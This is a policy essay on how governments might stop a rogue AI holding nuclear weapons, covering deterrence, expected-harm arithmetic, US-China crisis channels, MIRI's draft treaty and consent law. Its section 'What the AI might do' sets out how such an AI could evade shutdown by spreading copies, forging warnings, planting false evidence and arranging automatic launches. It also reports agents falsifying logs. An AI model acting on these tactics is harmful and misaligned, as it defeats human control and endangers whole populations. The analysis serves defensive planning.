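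They also point out that MAIM works only if the governments involved already believe in it. A leader who does not expect sabotage will not be deterred by it, and may not understand an attack when it comes. They expect the arrangement to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will eventually let developers train advanced AI without huge data centres. They do not reject deterrence altogether, since an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war and they cannot say whether deterrence or a race is more dangerous.

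Their point about missiles seems the most serious because it removes MAIM's appeal, which is that it offers a range of responses short of war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's argument depends on sabotage remaining fairly easy, and nobody has tested this against a well-defended project.

### Sabotage of an AI that the rival does not control

MAIM is meant to deter a government from building a dangerous AI. Once a nuclear-armed AI is running in the rival's territory, it is too late for deterrence, and the rival may want to be rid of the AI as much as anyone. The steps on MAIM's escalation ladder then have different uses.

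| Step on the ladder | Use against a rival's project | Use against a rogue AI on the rival's soil |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Shows how advanced the project is | Helps locate the AI and establish whether the rival controls it |
| Covert sabotage | Spoils the training of a new model | Little use if the AI has already finished training |
| Open cyberattack | Disables computers, cooling or power | Could stop a site without a missile, but the AI may defend it |
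| Physical attack | Destroys the site | Could stop a site, but the rival may misread the attack |
| Wider hostilities | Punish the government for continuing | Put pressure on a government that may be unable to stop the AI |

Escalating slowly gives a human government time to understand the message and back down, but it would also give a rogue AI time to copy itself. The striking state therefore has to choose between reassuring the rival with gradual steps and surprising the AI with a sudden one. It can partly avoid this trade-off by explaining the steps to the rival before any crisis, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

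The argument about loss of control does apply to a nuclear-armed rival. If the great powers had openly accepted that an AI outside human control was a danger to all of them, a rival would find a strike easier to understand. But it could agree that such an AI must be stopped and still object to a foreign power doing so with missiles, insisting on doing the job itself.

Placing data centres far from cities would still reduce deaths, and inspections would still help establish what was running. The most useful proposal for a rogue AI is joint off-switches, which *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions only briefly. These would let governments disable a project together. A rival that had helped design such a switch would have less reason to suspect a trick when someone proposed using it.

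The critics' objection about cyberattacks is stronger against a rogue AI, because it would be defending its own existence, whereas a human-run project might use AI to help defend its networks. Their objection that MAIM is temporary matters less in a single emergency, since a strike on a rogue AI has to work only once, but it matters a great deal over the longer term. If advanced AI needs fewer and fewer computers, more rogue AIs will be able to survive on a single site, and more crises will depend on what the rival does.

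### What the AI might do

Planners who treat the AI as a fixed target overlook the possibility that it is planning too. No AI is known to have planned for a nuclear standoff, so what follows is argument about what a capable AI could do if it were trying to keep running.

A nuclear-armed rival is an obvious choice for an AI that wants a host dangerous to attack, but such countries tend to have capable security services that might find it. The AI might do better by spreading copies across several countries that distrust one another. Each government could switch off only the copies in its own territory, and might hesitate to do so if it suspected its rivals of keeping theirs.

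The AI could also choose which computer centre to copy itself into. A copy in a centre that serves the rival's nuclear command would be harder to attack than one in a commercial cloud, but such a centre would also be harder for the AI to enter.

False evidence could set the governments against each other. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that states could use AI as a "fog of war machine", creating elaborate deceptions to hide what is happening. A rogue AI could do this on its own behalf. It might show the rival a false missile warning, or show the striking state false signs that the AI was running in the rival's most sensitive military site. If the second deception worked, the striking state would attack the wrong building, the rival would have strong reason to retaliate, and the AI would be safe elsewhere.

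Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Faking a missile attack would be far harder. Still, if the evidence points straight to the one building whose destruction would cause a war, that is a reason to check it again by means the AI cannot control, such as human sources or physical measurements.

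The AI might fire its nuclear weapons when attacked. Firing uses up the weapons that give it leverage, so an AI that wants to survive has a reason to wait. That reason disappears once it expects to be destroyed within the hour. If it notices preparations for a strike, it might fire before the strike begins.

The AI could attack the host. Suppose a conventional missile from the striking state is about to hit the data centre, and the AI detonates a nuclear weapon over one of the host's cities. The host's leaders, having seen the missile on radar just before the explosion, would naturally blame the striking state. Scientists can learn a lot about a weapon's origin from its debris, but this takes days. If the AI had seized the weapon from the striking state, the debris would also point to that state, even though the AI had detonated it.

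This possibility gives the striking state a reason to warn the host, even if it doesn't care about the host's safety. It also gives the host a reason to listen, because the AI may be as dangerous to the host's cities as to anyone else's.

### When a strike lowers the expected harm

To illustrate how these risks combine, suppose that the AI fires with probability 0.10 if governments leave it alone, that a failed strike raises this probability to 0.60, and that a successful strike reduces it to zero.

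At the 0.53 chance of stopping all six sites estimated earlier, the strike fails with probability 0.47. The chance that the AI fires is then

$$0.47 \times 0.60 \approx 0.28$$

The strike almost triples the risk it was meant to remove, before counting any reaction from the rival. With a 0.95 chance of success, the risk falls to 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03, which is seven percentage points lower than if the AI were left alone.

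If a war with the rival would be five times as bad as the AI firing, a 1.4 per cent added chance of that war cancels the whole gain, because 5 × 0.014 = 0.07. Few governments could honestly say that a missile attack on a nuclear-armed rival carried less than a 1.4 per cent chance of war.

The same calculation works for other numbers. Let *p* be the chance that the strike succeeds, *q* the chance that the AI fires if left alone, and *f* the chance that it fires after a failed strike. Let *w* be the added chance of war, and *c* how many times worse that war would be than the AI firing. Striking lowers the expected harm when

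$$(1-p)f + cw < q$$

The table starts from the case with a 0.95 chance of success and changes one number at a time. The last column gives the added chance of war at which striking and leaving the AI alone are equally bad.

| Change | Chance that the AI fires after a strike | Added chance of war that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 1.4% |
| The strike is certain to succeed | 0 | 2.0% |
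| The strike succeeds with probability 0.53 | 0.28 | There is no gain to cancel |
| A failed strike makes the AI fire with probability 0.30, not 0.60 | 0.015 | 1.7% |
| War is only as bad as the AI firing | 0.03 | 7.0% |
| War is 20 times as bad | 0.03 | 0.35% |
| The AI would fire with probability 0.50 if left alone | 0.03 | 9.4% |
| The AI would fire with probability 0.90 if left alone | 0.03 | 17.4% |

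If *q* is 0.10 and *f* is 0.60, a strike must have at least a 0.83 probability of success to lower the chance of the AI firing. Using better weapons to raise the probability further adds little, and even a perfect strike cannot justify more than a 2 per cent added chance of war.

After that, the result depends mainly on how likely the AI is to fire if left alone. An AI that has only gained access to nuclear weapons may belong near the top of the table, while one that has set a deadline and already carried out a similar threat belongs near the bottom. In that case, even the poor strike, with its 0.53 chance of success, lowers the chance of the AI firing from 0.90 to 0.28, and a 12 per cent added chance of war would be needed to cancel the gain.

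How much worse a full nuclear war with the rival would be than an attack by the AI depends on how many weapons the AI controls. If the AI has one warhead and the rival has thousands, the war could be hundreds of times worse. If the AI controls a large arsenal, the two outcomes might be about equally bad. A government can therefore make a much better decision about whether to strike if it knows how many weapons the AI can use, rather than only that the AI has some.

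The calculation assumes that a successful strike ends the danger. That would be wrong if the AI had arranged for a launch if its computers stopped responding. In the case with a 0.95 chance of success, a roughly 7 per cent chance that such an arrangement exists and works would cancel the gain from striking, even with no risk of war.

It also assumes that leaving the AI alone carries no risk of war with the rival. If the AI is trying to provoke one, the strike adds less risk than it seems to. Nobody could estimate these probabilities with any precision, but a government can use the numbers to decide which questions to investigate in the hours it has left. Finding out whether the AI intends to fire, and how the rival would react, may help more than adding another missile to the attack.

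### Warning the rival before a launch

A warning can lower the chance of war, but only if it reaches the people watching the radar. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recall an old saying about nuclear crises, that there is always someone who doesn't get the word. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. It had told Russia in advance, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews. The crews saw what looked like a missile from an American submarine, and President Boris Yeltsin's aides brought him the case used to authorise a nuclear launch. The rocket landed in the sea, far from Russia.

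A useful warning would give the launch point, the route, the number of missiles, the target and the time of arrival, so that the rival could check each detail against its own sensors. The striking state would also promise that nothing else was coming. The rival could then treat any additional missile as a reason to doubt the whole message. This is another reason for the striking state to keep the attack small, and to leave its nuclear forces at their normal alert level if it can accept the risk.

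A warning forged by the AI might be worse than none, because it could lead the rival to ignore a real attack or to expect one that nobody had planned. To guard against forgery, the two governments could exchange codes on paper and rely on officials who know each other.

It is hard to decide when to warn the rival. With a day's notice, it can check the evidence and perhaps deal with the AI on its own, but it can also move its air defences or accidentally tip off the AI. If the warning comes only as the missiles launch, the rival has just minutes to decide whether to believe it.

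The earlier numbers allow a rough estimate of when a day's delay is worthwhile. Suppose the AI's 10 per cent chance of firing is spread evenly over a month, which makes the chance on any one day about 0.35 per cent. If war is five times as bad as the AI firing, a day spent talking to the rival is worth it if the talks lower the chance of war by more than 0.07 percentage points. If the delay also alerts the AI and lowers the strike's chance of success by one percentage point, the talks need to lower the chance of war by about 0.19 points. These are small reductions to expect from talking to the government whose territory is about to be bombed. If only an hour remained before a credible deadline, the same reasoning would favour a much shorter conversation.

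### Acting with the rival

It would be better still for the rival to shut down its own site, because its radar crews would then have no strike to misread. Suppose the shutdown has an overall chance of success of only 0.90, against 0.95 for a strike, and the AI would then fire with probability 0.06 instead of 0.03. The shutdown is still the better choice if the strike would add more than a 0.6 per cent chance of war.

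In the six-site example, the AI needs only one site, so strikes must disable every site that the host countries leave on. If only the ally switches off its sites, the chance that all three remaining strikes succeed is 0.73, below the 0.83 needed to make the AI less likely to fire. If the rival switches off its site too, the chance rises to 0.81, still slightly too low. The neutral host also has to act, or the strikes on its two sites have to be more reliable than the example assumes.

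All the governments would have to act at the same moment and check one another's work. If the striking state closed some of its own data centres to show good faith, each side could send observers to the other's sites. The observers would make it harder for the rival to secretly keep a copy of the AI.

The rival might still refuse. It may think the AI threatens only its enemy, or hope to gain control of the AI. The striking state could point out that an AI able to use one country's weapons may be able to use another's. It should also say what it will do if the rival cooperates, including what it will keep secret about the rival's computers. Players in RAND's exercise saw a conflict between mobilising against China and asking for its help, so a government that may need the rival's engineers should call the rival before it starts moving its forces.

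### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI emergencies, which might also serve for this kind of call. The White House called it a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". China's State Council used almost the same words but wrote "AI", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries.

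In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and Chinese governments were still setting up the channel, which would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

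The governments also have to decide what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. He said both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

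China seems to want firm rules. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary that cites people close to the Chinese negotiators, predicted that the November talks would cover what counts as a serious loss of control. It also called for rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what to do about a government that stays silent. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) dated the talks to 27 November.

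An agreement along these lines would mostly cover a government that had lost control of an AI and needed to warn others. If a nuclear-armed AI were running abroad, the threatened state might instead find it first and have to tell the host. The host might then hear the warning as an accusation, or as notice of an attack. The two governments would do well to agree on separate wording for "we have lost control of an AI", "we think one is running in your country" and "we are about to act".

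Since September the two countries have agreed on principles more than procedures. Presidents Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi also called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

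The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement would help if it kept a human between an AI and a launch, though a rogue AI could still try to deceive that human. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement.

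Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, also met in Shenzhen and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks (Republic World's *Russia, China, US Adopt 'Declaration Towards Peace', Commit To Nuclear Risk Reduction*). Russia's part matters because an American missile aimed at China might fly over Russia. But the declaration set no deadline or format for the talks, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals had expired in February (Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*).

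The American and Chinese militaries have some practice talking to each other. From 18 to 20 November, their officers met in Shanghai to review their rules for safe encounters between ships and aircraft, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). Those rules deal with accidents at close range, a much smaller problem than a missile aimed at a data centre. Still, the officers who would have to judge what that missile meant are more likely to believe a warning from people they have met.

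VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can currently bear. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in Miami in December (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). They could agree there on a modest step, such as regular test messages to measure how long a warning takes to get from one president to the other and then to the officers at the radar screens, the step at which Norway's message failed in 1995.

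## Agreements made in advance that would permit a strike

A host state that learns of a rogue AI may have only hours to decide whether to let a foreign air force bomb one of its data centres. Governments could agree on the terms years earlier, when parliaments have time to debate them. No known agreement in force permits a strike on a rogue AI. The most explicit proposal for one comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence until someone knows how to make it safe.

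### MIRI's Protective Actions

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the institute's draft. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of AI training runs, restrict some research and monitor large groups of chips. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not yet exist. Article XII would let members take "Protective Actions", up to and including military force, against anyone who tried to build superintelligence anyway.

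A member could act on credible evidence that a state or other actor was developing or deploying superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or was about to. The target could be a member or a non-member. The member acting would judge the evidence itself and would not need prior approval from the agreement's governing body, the Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China.

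Force is a last resort under the draft. Except in emergencies, a member would first try other measures, such as sanctions, restrictions on assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The examples don't include asking the host country to cut power to the AI's computers, which would be the most useful step against a rogue AI.

If milder measures failed, the member could sabotage the project through computer networks, seize the chips, or destroy or disable them by military means. Its action would have to be necessary and proportionate, but the duty to limit civilian harm applies only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The law of armed conflict is stricter, because it forbids excessive harm to civilians even if complying makes the mission fail. The International Law Association's *Use of Force* (2022), an interim report on military assistance by request, points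 out that this law still applies when the host consents.

The acting state would publish a statement when it began the action, or as soon as security allowed. The statement would have to explain the action's purpose, identify the activities and assets under attack, and commit the state to stopping under stated conditions. The state could not use the action to seize territory, take resources or change a government. It would have to stop when the coalition certified that the activities had ended, when the chips were verifiably surrendered or destroyed, or when the state itself decided that the threat had passed.

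Members, including the one whose data centre was struck, would promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or an act of aggression, and not to answer it with reprisals or sanctions. The Executive Council would then review the action. If it found the action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it could order extra monitoring, make the acting state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. But according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, the council decides by unanimous consensus, so the United States could block a finding against its own strike unless the acting state had to abstain.

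An earlier version, *Article XII*, appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its trigger, permitted means and promise not to retaliate are almost the same as in the later version. But in the earlier version, a new international agency certifies that the activities have ended, and the Executive Council reports its reviews to a conference of the members. The later version drops the report, so smaller members would lose a chance to object.

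Similar agreements often leave the threat of force implicit. Scher and colleagues spell it out because they think clear consequences deter better, and because a written rule can limit abuse. They cite as precedents the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors, among others. These cases show that states attack programmes they fear, but they are poor evidence that a treaty can make such an attack lawful, because the target had not agreed to the attack in any of them.

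### A rogue AI that is already running

Article XII is meant to stop people from building or releasing superintelligence, so it might not cover a nuclear-armed AI. An AI could deceive a few officers without surpassing humans at everything. Suppose a company trained the AI lawfully before the agreement took effect, and the AI later escaped. Nobody would be developing superintelligence, and running an existing model breaks no limit on training. A lawyer might call the AI itself an "other actor", but Article XII would still apply only if the AI was superintelligent or was trying to build a superintelligence.

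The AI might also run on too few computers to attract attention. Members would have to keep any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored site. That limit is sensible for preventing large training runs, but 16 H100s are enough to run a large model that has already been trained, so a copy of the AI could operate in an unmonitored office.

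The timetable is also too slow. A member would have 24 hours to admit inspectors after the Executive Council ordered an inspection, and five days to clarify a complaint. An AI that had threatened to launch in 24 hours might do so before the inspectors got in. The conditions for stopping would also need to change. Destroying the known chips could satisfy Article XII, but it would not show that people had regained control of the weapons or that no copy of the AI survived.

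An older proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would have governments make and regularly test emergency plans for halting a training run or cutting off access to a dangerous model, and set up a hotline between leaders. The draft treaty has no clause on force, but it is in one way a better template, because a host country that had practised shutting down a data centre would be more useful against a rogue AI than one that had only agreed to let someone bomb it.

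### What a treaty cannot change

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty cannot impose duties on a state that has not accepted them. Article XII's promise not to retaliate would therefore bind only members. If a member bombed an outsider's data centre, the outsider would keep all its usual rights, including any right to defend itself. Scher and colleagues justify strikes on outsiders partly as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but self-defence is a weak ground for attacking a project that has not yet produced anything dangerous.

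MIRI hopes to attract non-members by offering members supervised access to the coalition's computers and denying advanced chips to everyone else. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and help neutralise its chips. If the former member then raced towards superintelligence, it would remain a target for Protective Actions. The coalition might well attack it, but the agreement would no longer provide the consent that could make the attack lawful.

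Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's Charter duties prevail over its other treaties. A host state can still consent to a strike in advance, because a strike it validly accepts does not breach the Charter's ban on force. If the consent is missing or no longer valid, the ban applies and overrides whatever the treaty permits.

A treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, such as the ban on aggression, when states conclude it. The Vienna Convention does not let states remove the offending clause and keep the rest. One unlawful clause on force could therefore void MIRI's entire agreement, including the monitoring of chips. It would be safer to put consent to force in a separate, optional protocol.

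### Whether a host can withdraw on the day

Lawyers disagree about whether consent given years earlier is enough. Giorgio Gaja, who reported to the International Law Commission in 2006, accepted that a state may consent to a specific intervention. But he thought a general consent, letting another state intervene "on its own initiative", would conflict with a peremptory norm. Article XII looks very like this general consent, because each member would decide for itself when to act.

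The Institute of International Law's *Military assistance on request* (2011), a resolution by a private body of leading lawyers, similarly requires the host to make a fresh request for each case, even when a treaty already provides for assistance, and allows it to withdraw consent at any time. The resolution covers only unrest and terrorism short of civil war, so it does not directly govern a strike on a rogue AI.

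State practice does not settle whether an advance agreement permits a strike that the host government opposes when the time comes. France signed defence treaties with most of its former African colonies and used them to justify interventions from 1964 onwards. But Nolte (2011), in *Intervention by Invitation*, explains that those treaties provided for French help at the African government's request, so they do not show what happens when a government objects. He adds that states have not universally accepted that agreeing in advance changes the usual legal standards.

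Buchan and Tsagourias (2023), in *Intervention by invitation and the scope of state consent*, argue that a state can consent to intervention in advance by treaty. They wrote after a coup in Niger, when the West African bloc ECOWAS gave the new military rulers a week to restore the elected president or face intervention. Niger belonged to the bloc, whose 1999 protocol provides for intervention if someone overthrows an elected government, and Buchan and Tsagourias regard that as sufficient consent. In their view, force that a state has agreed to falls outside the ban on the use of force, so it cannot breach a peremptory norm. They think a state that changes its mind must leave the treaty by the proper procedure. They also argue that requiring fresh consent would make such clauses useless, since people who had just seized power would never give it.

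That last argument matters for a rogue AI because if the host country can withdraw its consent on the day of the strike, the AI has a reason to threaten the host's capital. A host might want to bind itself in advance so that the AI could gain nothing by making that threat.

Buchan and Tsagourias are less convincing when they infer from a 2005 judgment of the International Court of Justice that consent given in a formal treaty must be formally withdrawn. Congo had allowed Ugandan troops onto its territory but turned against them in 1998, in a withdrawal of consent that Lieblich (2014) examines. The court held that Congo could withdraw its consent without formalities. But it found that Congo's consent predated the agreement the two countries had signed, so it did not have to decide whether a state can informally withdraw consent that comes from a treaty alone.

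They also rely on the fact that ECOWAS's members empowered its institutions to decide when to intervene. MIRI's Article XII would leave that decision to a single state.

The difficulty lies partly in the ban on force, which supposedly allows no derogation yet has well-recognised exceptions. Butchard's *Territorial Integrity, Political Independence, and Consent* starts from this puzzle. If a state can consent to a particular strike an hour beforehand, it is hard to see why consenting to the same strike a year beforehand should be void. It is much riskier to assume that the consent still holds if the state clearly refuses on the day, because the striking state would then be bombing an unwilling country based on a disputed theory.

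The agreement could state that a refusal does not count if the AI has threatened the host. Someone would then have to decide whether the host's leaders were refusing out of fear or because they doubted the evidence, and lawyers who require consent at the time of the strike would reject the rule anyway. It seems better to accept that the host can withdraw its consent, and to make a withdrawal hard to forge.

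### Four earlier agreements

When Cyprus became independent in 1960, it signed a Treaty of Guarantee with Britain, Greece and Turkey. Each of the three guarantors reserved the right to take action "with the sole aim" of restoring the constitutional settlement if someone breached it and the three could not act together. Cyprus later argued that "action" did not include force, and that the UN Charter would override the clause if it did. Turkey cited the treaty when it invaded in July 1974, five days after a coup backed by Greece's military rulers. The coup collapsed within days, but Turkish forces advanced further in August and still hold more than a third of the island.

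Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act gives the union a right to intervene in a member state over war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity, if the members' heads of state decide to do so. In December 2015 the union told Burundi to accept a force to protect civilians or face intervention. Burundi refused, and the next month the union decided that the situation did not warrant sending the force. The lawyer Erika de Wet takes African practice as evidence that a host state can always withdraw its consent. Buchan and Tsagourias reply that governments doubted whether Burundi's situation was grave enough, and that few objected on legal grounds.

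The Proliferation Security Initiative is an American-led effort, launched in 2003, to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction. As part of it, the United States signed ship-boarding agreements with 11 countries, including several where many merchant ships are registered. The 2004 agreement with Liberia covers suspect ships in international waters. If Liberia acknowledges an American request to board but does not answer within two hours, the United States may assume it has permission. In 2011 Belize, which had also signed an agreement, gave the US Navy permission to inspect a ship suspected of carrying North Korean missile technology to Myanmar. The captain refused to let the sailors aboard, and they did not force their way on, but the ship turned back.

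Somalia's transitional government asked for help against pirates in 2008. That June, Security Council Resolution 1816 allowed states working with the government to enter Somali waters and use "all necessary means" against pirates for six months. The government had to name those states to the UN in advance. A later resolution also allowed operations on land, and in May 2012 European Union helicopters destroyed pirates' equipment on a Somali beach. The Council kept renewing the permission until it lapsed in 2022.

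| Agreement | What the host accepted | Who decides | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyprus Treaty of Guarantee, 1960 | "Action" to restore the settlement | Any one guarantor, if joint action proves impossible | Turkey invaded in 1974 |
| African Union, Article 4(h), 2000 | Intervention over mass atrocities | The heads of state together | The union threatened Burundi but did not intervene |
| American ship-boarding agreements, from 2004 | Searches of suspect ships in international waters | The country of registration, whose silence may count as consent | Few public cases |
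| Resolution 1816, 2008 | Force against pirates in its waters | The host and the Security Council | Foreign navies relied on it and its successors for years |

The Somali permission was narrow and temporary, and the government wanted the pirates gone. The vague, permanent permission in Cyprus helped Turkey justify an occupation. Four cases are too few to show that the wording made the difference. Turkey lies about 40 miles from Cyprus and wanted to protect the Turkish Cypriots, so it might have invaded without a treaty. Still, Turkey stayed despite having promised to act "with the sole aim" of restoring the settlement, and MIRI's ban on permanent occupation would depend on the same kind of promise.

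The Liberian agreement is useful because it settles in advance how to treat a government's failure to reply. But boarding a ship on the high seas happens outside Liberian territory, and the search is unlikely to kill anyone, so a government that accepts this rule for ships may still refuse it for missile strikes on its territory.

### Terms for a standing agreement

An agreement on rogue AI could require every member to shut down a nuclear-armed AI on its own territory, with consent to a strike covered in an optional protocol. A government that would never consent to a foreign missile strike on its territory could then still promise to cut power to the AI's computers.

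The agreement should permit a strike only under narrow conditions. It could require that an AI outside human control can launch a nuclear weapon, or credibly threatens to have one launched, and that the AI is running at an identified site. Building a powerful AI would not be enough, and neither would ordinary hacking. Narrow conditions make it harder to use the agreement as a pretext, though they may also rule out acting earlier, when it would be safer.

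Someone other than the striking state and the host should certify that the agreed trigger for a strike has been met. The Security Council could do this, but a veto might block the decision, and a joint body of two rival states could easily deadlock. A panel of five experts from uninvolved countries, on call at all hours, would be faster.

The number of votes the panel needs to certify an alarm matters a lot. Suppose that each expert has a 10 per cent chance of accepting a false alarm and a 90 per cent chance of recognising a real case, and that only one alarm in 100 is real. If three votes are enough, about 54 per cent of certified alarms will be real. Requiring four raises that to 95 per cent, but the panel will miss about 8 per cent of real cases instead of 1 per cent. The threatened state might prefer three votes, but a host would have good reason to insist on four.

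This assumes that the experts make their mistakes independently, but forged evidence that fools one of them may fool them all.

Compensation should not depend on fault. A large data centre can cost tens of billions of dollars, and a host country will not want to spend ten years in court recovering the money. The agreement's members could pay into a fund in advance, and a state that knowingly used false evidence to justify a strike could owe a multiple of the damage.

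The host will also want help protecting itself from the AI, and a promise that nobody will blame it for the AI if it acts in time. Its allies need to know about the protocol too, because they might retaliate for a strike without knowing that the host had accepted it. They would have no right to retaliate in that case, since the International Court of Justice held in *Nicaragua* that a state can claim collective self-defence only if the victim says it has been attacked and asks for help.

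A short clause could read as follows:

1. This clause applies when an AI outside human control can launch a nuclear weapon, or credibly threatens to have one launched, and is running at an identified site in a member's territory.
2. Five experts from uninvolved states examine the evidence. The clause takes effect if at least four of them agree within four hours.
3. The host then has 12 hours to disconnect the site and cut its power, with observers present.
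4. If the site is still running, and stopping it is necessary to prevent a launch, a state named in the protocol may disable it. That state must use the least destructive means likely to work, may attack nothing else and may not use nuclear weapons.
5. The host may withdraw its consent until the last moment at which the striking state can call off the attack. It does so by a coded message from two named officials. If it sends no message, its consent stands.
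6. The striking state warns every nuclear-armed state before launching anything, and pays for the damage whoever was at fault.
7. The permission ends after 48 hours. The protocol lapses for any host that does not renew it every two years.

Members could agree in advance on the wording of the warning in paragraph 6 and send it through existing links or the channel that the United States and China are setting up.

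### The clause and the six sites

In the invented example, suppose that the ally and the neutral host have accepted the clause but the nuclear-armed rival has not. The AI threatens to launch in 24 hours. The experts take four hours, and the hosts have until hour 16. An attack that starts then and takes six hours would hit at hour 22, two hours before the threatened launch.

If the AI needs at least four of its six sites, the ally's shutdown is enough, and paragraph 4 does not permit a strike on the neutral host.

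If the AI needs two sites, the neutral host's two must stop as well. The earlier figures gave a 0.49 chance of destroying both once the AI had been alerted. Suppose that the neutral host would shut them down with probability 0.5 if it had agreed to nothing, and 0.9 if it had signed and rehearsed. If the striking state attacks whenever the host fails to act, the chance of stopping the AI is

$$\text{Without the agreement: } 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.49 \approx 0.75$$

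$$\text{With the agreement: } 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.49 \approx 0.95$$

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the shutdown. If the agreement did not permit a strike, and the striking state respected that, the chance would still be 0.90.

Supporters of a clause permitting force would reply that the host is more likely to cut the power if it expects a strike otherwise. If removing the clause lowered the chance of a shutdown from 0.9 to 0.7, the chance of stopping the AI would fall from 0.95 to 0.70. The case for the clause therefore depends mainly on whether it makes hosts more likely to act, and nobody has evidence on that. Rehearsing the shutdown might achieve as much without the threat.

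If the AI can keep running from only one site, the agreement cannot end the threat unless the rival joins. The rival will almost certainly not consent to a missile strike, but it might accept a duty to shut down its own site in front of observers if the other members accept the same duty.

### Abuse, hosting and warning the AI

A government could use the clause as a pretext for destroying a competitor's data centre. Outside experts and a narrow trigger make this harder, and having to pay for the damage makes it expensive. States might also treat permission for one kind of strike as a precedent for others. The Security Council faced this worry over Somalia, and expressly stated in Resolution 1816 that the resolution creates no new customary law. A protocol on rogue AI could include a similar sentence, though a government looking for a precedent might ignore it.

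The AI could also abuse the agreement by planting false evidence against a building it wanted the members to destroy. This is another reason for a shutdown by the host country to come before any strike.

Countries that want data centres may fear that signing such an agreement will scare off investors. Most AI construction in the Gulf continued even after real attacks, which is some evidence against this. Domestic politics may be a bigger obstacle, since few governments would want to tell voters that a foreign state may bomb the country under certain conditions. If many host countries don't sign, the AI can move to one of them.

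The countries that control the supply of AI chips could make the duty to shut down a condition of buying them. This economic pressure would probably not make the agreement void, because the Vienna Convention's rule on coercion of states covers only the threat or use of force. Using the same pressure to obtain consent to a strike would be less wise, because a host that signed only to get chips would be more likely to withdraw its consent when a strike was imminent.

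If members published the clause, the AI would know how long it had. In the example, no strike would be likely before hour 16, and the AI could spend that time copying itself or decide to launch early. Members could let the experts shorten the deadlines and keep the methods of attack, the codes and the list of sites in a confidential annex.

The parties could not sensibly keep the whole agreement secret. Article 102 of the UN Charter requires members to register their treaties, and a state cannot invoke an unregistered one before the Security Council or the International Court of Justice. Nuclear powers that had never heard of the agreement would also be less likely to believe a warning sent under it. If the AI knows that the host has promised to cut the power and has practised doing so, it may see less point in threatening the host.
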